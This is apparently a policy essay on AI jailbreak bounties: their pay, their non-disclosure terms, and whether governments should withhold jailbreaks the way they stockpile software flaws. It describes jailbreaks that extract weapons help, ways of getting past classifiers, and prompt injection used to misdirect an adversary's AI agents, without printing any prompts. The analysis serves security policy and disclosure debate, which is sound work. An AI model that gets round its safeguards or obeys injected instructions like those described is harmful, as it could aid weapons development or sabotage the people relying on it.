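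A large jailbreak prize can still be poor pay for an expert who is unlikely to win it. If 50 hours of work gives an expert a 2 per cent chance of earning $25,000, the expected payment is $500, or $10 an hour. Looking for ordinary software flaws may be a better use of the time. OpenAI now offers up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in its main products, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The $50,000 jailbreak reward compares well with these sums, but people who look for software flaws can also earn smaller amounts along the way, whereas OpenAI promises partial awards for jailbreaks only "at our discretion".

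Jailbreaking contests and bounties compete for the same people. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its jailbreaking contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If jailbreakers behave like the people who look for software bugs on HackerOne, some will leave an old bounty for a new contest, and the old bounty's safeguards will seem to have improved because fewer people are testing them.

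Even if nobody won a thorough bounty, dangerous jailbreaks could still exist. A technique that got the model to answer seven of the eight chemical weapons questions would not count as a universal jailbreak, but it could still help an attacker a great deal. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that an attacker without expert training needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that its protection is weaker if a few answers are enough.

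### What the non-disclosure agreements forbid

The paid programmes only admit people who agree to keep their work secret. The secrecy agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after a fix.

Suppose Hana joins Alder's bounty under terms like these and reports her poison jailbreak. She can't publish a general account of it, even years later. If Alder rejects the report as unimportant, she can't show it to other experts to prove that Alder was wrong. She also can't safely tell a government agency that the jailbreak exists. The agreements don't clearly allow her to warn Birch, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found, so an independent finder without a lawyer would probably stay silent. Alder could pass on the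 warning itself, but the published terms don't commit it to doing so.

The case for secrecy is that a jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone cause serious harm, and a short description may be enough to reproduce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize the agreements but accept that these help prevent a finder from publishing before the developer has had time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also cut details that could help attackers from their own public safety reports.

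This reason justifies an embargo, and perhaps permanent secrecy for the prompt and the harmful answers, but it doesn't justify forbidding Hana to say that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that Alder fixed it in May. The technique may still work on other companies' models, which is the best argument both for secrecy after Alder's fix and for letting her warn those companies.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to nondisclosure agreements in general. She asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps for no money at all. Her objection applies well to jailbreak bounties, because most participants will earn nothing and must still keep quiet. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News raised similar objections and added that participants couldn't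 appeal a rejection. One said the work matched their interests but an agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many experts decided not to take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow the agreements, following their clearinghouse proposal, so that participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also let participants inform governments and other affected developers. A developer would lose little from these exceptions except some control over its reputation.

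### Anthropic's programme without an agreement

Anthropic already accepts most of these terms in its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The table compares that programme, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, with the paid bounties:

| | Anthropic's weapons bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
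| Top reward | $26,000 in 2025 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Publishing after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent | Forbidden by the agreement | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Warning another developer | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

The cyber terms resemble those of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws. As of May 2026, that bounty's policy supports a finder's right to publish after agreeing on the timing, and says Anthropic will never try to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them, which finders who aren't admitted to the weapons bounty can use. Its promise to reply within three working days covers only software flaws.

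Weapons jailbreaks may deserve stricter rules than cyber jailbreaks, because people can't be patched against a poison the way software can be patched against a known flaw. That difference affects what a finder should publish, but it isn't a reason to keep Birch uninformed. Anthropic could permit warnings to other developers under its weapons bounty, as it does under its cyber programme, without making any prompt public.

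Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that was before the programme had received any reports. Anthropic does not seem to have published figures since. Because this programme is open to everyone, comparing its figures with those from the paid bounties would help show whether money or openness attracts more good reports.

### Whether bounties keep jailbreaks off the market

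Supporters hope that bounties attract finders who would otherwise publish or sell their jailbreaks. *Recommendation*, an online proposal written when users were competing to provoke Bing's new chatbot, complained that successful users were rewarded with fame instead of money or better models. A bounty could change that, but if finders must agree not to talk about their success, they give up fame for a small chance of money. The cyber programme lets finders publicise their work but doesn't pay them.

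The invited bounties of 2024 and the public challenge probably attracted very few reports that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. They tested safeguards that no customer was using yet, so a jailbreak had little value to a criminal, and most participants would never have looked for one without the contest. The bounties were therefore useful as tests, but they don't show what people do after finding a jailbreak of a model in everyday use. Permanent programmes for released models, such as the one OpenAI has run since July, are more likely to attract reports that would otherwise go elsewhere.

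Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, and says it might raise its rewards if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than it pays. It considers a damaging sale unlikely, because the seller would have to find a jailbreak well before anyone else, and every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic and forgo the bounty. This argument is plausible for weapons, where few people have an innocent reason to look for jailbreaks. It is less convincing for hacking, because Fable 5's safeguards interrupt the work of many skilled programmers and so give them more reason to look. Anthropic nonetheless pays for weapons jailbreaks but not for hacking ones.

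No public evidence shows what jailbreaks sell for, or how many finders turned down a buyer to claim a bounty. Developers could publish some missing figures without endangering anyone: how many people applied and were admitted, how many valid and duplicate reports they sent, what they earned, and how long each fix took. An independent researcher could also ask finders, in confidence, what they would have done with their last jailbreak if no bounty had existed. OpenAI's doubled reward offers another test. If bounties divert jailbreaks from publication, fewer working jailbreaks of its biology safeguards should have become public after July 2026 than before. OpenAI would have to allow for its newer models' stronger safeguards, which would also reduce the number.

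## Would a government gain by keeping a jailbreak secret?

An equities review of jailbreaks makes sense only if a government could gain by keeping one secret. Secret software flaws can be valuable, since the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. Public evidence about government use of jailbreaks is thin, so any estimate of their value depends mostly on reasoning about what an agency could do with one.

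### Three possible uses

An agency could use a jailbreak to get help that a foreign company's model would otherwise refuse. A blog post, Cyber World Mirror's *My experiments with AI Weaponization*, cites a report by Google's threat intelligence team that state-sponsored hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia had tried to use its Gemini model for offensive work. The Iranian groups wanted help studying defence organisations and researching vulnerabilities. These attempts show that government hackers want help from commercial models, but not that any of them had a secret jailbreak.

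An agency might also interfere with an adversary's AI agents. If a hostile army used an agent to schedule fuel deliveries, an intelligence service might try to make it send the fuel to the wrong depot. Planting instructions in a document that the agent reads would be prompt injection, but the attacker might also need a jailbreak if the model refused to follow them. Getting the text into a guarded military system may be harder than bypassing the model's safeguards. Bypassing safeguards can also affect how physical machines behave. The same blog post describes experiments in which researchers got a simulated self-driving car to ignore stop signs and a four-legged robot to enter restricted areas.

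The third use is getting around a domestic developer's refusal. A government and a developer can disagree about what a model should do, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models shows. An agency that lost such an argument could, in theory, jailbreak the model. If the developer found out, it would have good reason to end the early access to its models that it voluntarily gives the government.

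### Easier ways to get the same help

A government can often get a model with fewer safeguards by asking for it. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes how Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Most of those organisations were companies that make or defend important software, but a developer could make a similar agreement with a government. An agency with such an agreement would not risk losing access at the next classifier update. It would need a jailbreak only for work that the developer refused to support, or for a foreign model whose developer would not cooperate.

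An agency doesn't need a jailbreak to use an open-weight model, because it can retrain the model to stop refusing. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used one such model, Kimi K3, to discover new software vulnerabilities. In early July 2026, six of the seven best open models across three sets of evaluations were Chinese, so an American agency could download a Chinese model and use it in private. A jailbreak of a hosted model adds only the ability that model has beyond the best open one, and Aspen Digital considers that gap narrow.

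AI could still make jailbreaks of a target's AI agents more valuable to governments. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software companies may use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone can exploit them. Agencies that rely on hacking tools would then have fewer ways into a target's computers. If the target uses AI agents, tricking those agents might become an attractive substitute.

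### Who sees a jailbreak in use

An agency can usually exploit a software flaw without the vendor seeing it, because the attack is on the target's computer. A jailbreak of a hosted model goes to the developer's own servers, so the company that can fix the problem receives a copy every time the agency uses it.

The developer may not notice one jailbreak prompt among millions, especially if nobody has reported the technique, though it can search its records later. Repeated use is more likely to be noticed. If the developer had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each use (an invented figure), an agency that used the jailbreak 100 times would have only a 37 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A cyberattack with many steps could easily need that many requests.

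An intelligence agency's requests to a foreign chatbot also reveal what the agency wants. If American spies asked a Chinese company's chatbot for help breaking into a particular network, the company's records would show the target, and the Chinese state might obtain those records. A false account could hide who was asking, but the company would still have the request. This is a strong reason not to use a model hosted by a foreign company for secret work, even if the jailbreak works well.

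A government that uses a secret jailbreak is less likely to expose it when the adversary runs the model on its own computers, because the model's developer can't see the inputs. The adversary might still find the attack in its own logs. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects developers' monitoring of misuse to become "increasingly irrelevant" as people run more powerful models locally. He is writing about attackers, but their targets can run models locally too.

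### How long software flaws stay secret

A secret flaw also loses its value if someone else finds it and the vendor fixes it, and keeping it secret becomes dangerous if an attacker finds it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often others find the same flaw and got different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group that develops them. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and publicly disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

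*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. It counted 340 of them, or 12.7 per cent, as rediscovered, meaning that a second, independent party had also reported them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android, and in both cases more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

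| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 flaws from the records of four software projects |
| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else discloses the flaw publicly | A second party reports the flaw to the software maker |
| Rate | 5.76% in a typical year | 12.7% overall |

The samples explain much of the difference. A group that builds exploits may look in unusual places and use methods that other researchers don't. Bug bounties draw many people to the same popular products, often with the same tools. Herr and colleagues had published higher rates in July 2017, before they removed automatic duplicates and repeat reports by the same person. The corrected rates may be too low, because criminals don't report what they find and record-keeping is poor. For example, two teams found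 Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one.

The two studies may also disagree less than they appear to in the table. A steady loss of 5.76 per cent a year would give flaws an average life of about 17 years, much longer than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found. But 5.76 per cent is a median, and the rate varied widely between years, so the average loss was probably higher. An average life of 6.9 years would fit a steady loss of 13 or 14 per cent a year, which is close to the other study's overall rate. However, the 6.9-year average may include flaws whose lives ended for other reasons, such as disclosure by the group itself.

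Some people in the trade thought the 6.9-year estimate was too high. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, from the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. The RAND data offers some support, since exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Neither study measures how often a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps quiet. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) points out that the RAND rate could overstate this risk if rival agencies search in different places. The rate also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. Even so, Clary thought the low rate made it plausible that the VEP was working well while disclosing very little.

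### What AI has done to rediscovery

By 2026 these rates were probably out of date. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, said that its security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day (quoted in Willison 2026). Most of the reports were correct. The list was also getting daily duplicates, in which different people reported the same bug, and Tarreau said this had never happened before.

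In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" because people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools, Slashdot reported. The Linux project's new documentation says that several researchers often find such a bug on the same day. Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported, and the project now treats them as already public.

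Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes this as a move from sparse to dense sampling. A few experts who each examine small parts of a huge program seldom find the same flaw, but many AI systems that examine all of it often will.

Nobody can calculate a new yearly rate from these complaints, because they describe duplicate reports, not the flaws in an agency's stockpile. A flaw that was expensive to find may still stay secret for much longer, as Dahlman argued. Patching should also remove the flaws that are easy to find over time. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find others. For now, though, an agency would be unwise to assume that a flaw it found with a widely available AI tool will stay secret for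 a year.

### How long a jailbreak might stay secret

Nobody seems to have measured how often people independently find the same jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release, and UK AISI did so within hours, but CNAS doesn't say whether any of them used the same technique. These cases show that skilled teams can each find some jailbreak quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the teams will find the same one.

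A secret jailbreak can also stop working without anyone rediscovering it, because a classifier trained to block one technique often blocks related ones. It may also fail on a new model, as most of the older jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue seem to on Fable 5. But Anthropic may have trained its models against techniques it already knew, so a secret one might last longer.

If RAND's rate is right and others find 5.7 per cent of secret software flaws each year, a given flaw has about a 94 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. For jailbreaks, we have to invent the numbers. Suppose ten teams are testing the same model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a particular jailbreak in any month. The chance that none of them finds it in a month is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

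The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, as the table shows for a single month:

| Teams searching | 1% monthly chance each | 5% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |

Even the lowest figures add up over time. If ten teams each have a 1 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak in any given month, it has only a 30 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. To match the software figure of 94 per cent, each team's monthly chance would have to be about one in 2,000. That may be realistic for a very obscure technique, but probably not for one that an automated search found in an afternoon.

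The teams' chances may not be independent either. If all ten used the same tool, and either all found the jailbreak or none did, the jailbreak would have an 80 per cent chance of staying secret for the month instead of 11 per cent. But if the agency had also used that tool to find the jailbreak, it should expect each team's chance of finding it to be higher than 20 per cent.

If jailbreaks are quick to find, an agency also loses less by disclosing one. The group in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw it had already found into a working exploit. An agency that can find a new jailbreak in hours can soon replace the one it gives up. Each disclosure then protects the public less, since attackers can look for replacements too. But many attackers lack an expert team and can't replace a blocked jailbreak so easily.

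### When withholding would be reasonable

Withholding a jailbreak leaves everyone exposed to anyone else who finds it. Some former members of Boko Haram, the terrorist group that reportedly teaches jailbreaking, have said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons, according to Gleave. If a government knew how to get help with such weapons from Alder's chatbot and kept quiet, it would risk such a group finding the same technique. It would gain very little, because it could ask Alder for access. A government should therefore always tell a domestic developer about a dangerous jailbreak of its hosted model.

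In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, Ablon offers a good argument for secrecy when an adversary doesn't know about a flaw. She explains that publishing the flaw lets the adversary defend itself while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve. Stockpiling would then be the better choice. With ordinary software, stockpiling leaves the government's own citizens exposed, because the same public patch protects both sides.

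With jailbreaks, a government can sometimes avoid this choice. Alder and Birch can each block a technique on their own servers without revealing it, so officials could warn both companies and still use the jailbreak against a foreign system. Ordinary users of the foreign model, including any in the government's own country, would remain exposed, and either company could leak the warning. Still, Ablon's argument supports keeping the jailbreak secret from an adversary, but not from domestic developers.

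A secret jailbreak would be most useful against AI agents that an adversary's military or intelligence services run on their own computers. The government holding the jailbreak couldn't get access to these agents by agreement, and the model's developer wouldn't see the attack. If the agents used an open-weight model, telling its developer about the jailbreak would also protect fewer people, because copies already downloaded would remain unchanged.

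Even there, the agency would have to check whether it needed a secret technique. The prompt injection competition suggests that known methods may be enough against a weakly protected agent, while attacks that beat the best-protected model often work on others too. The techniques most worth keeping secret may therefore also endanger agents in the agency's own country, so it should test them on domestic models and warn the developers before using them. Businesses running the same open-weight model as the adversary would also need protection, perhaps a classifier installed by their hosting company.

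A government that withholds a jailbreak under these conditions should do so only for a particular operation, and for a few weeks at a time. The VEP reconsiders a secret software flaw once a year, which would be far too slow if other teams were testing the same model every month. If there is evidence that someone else is using the jailbreak to cause harm, the government should end the secrecy immediately.
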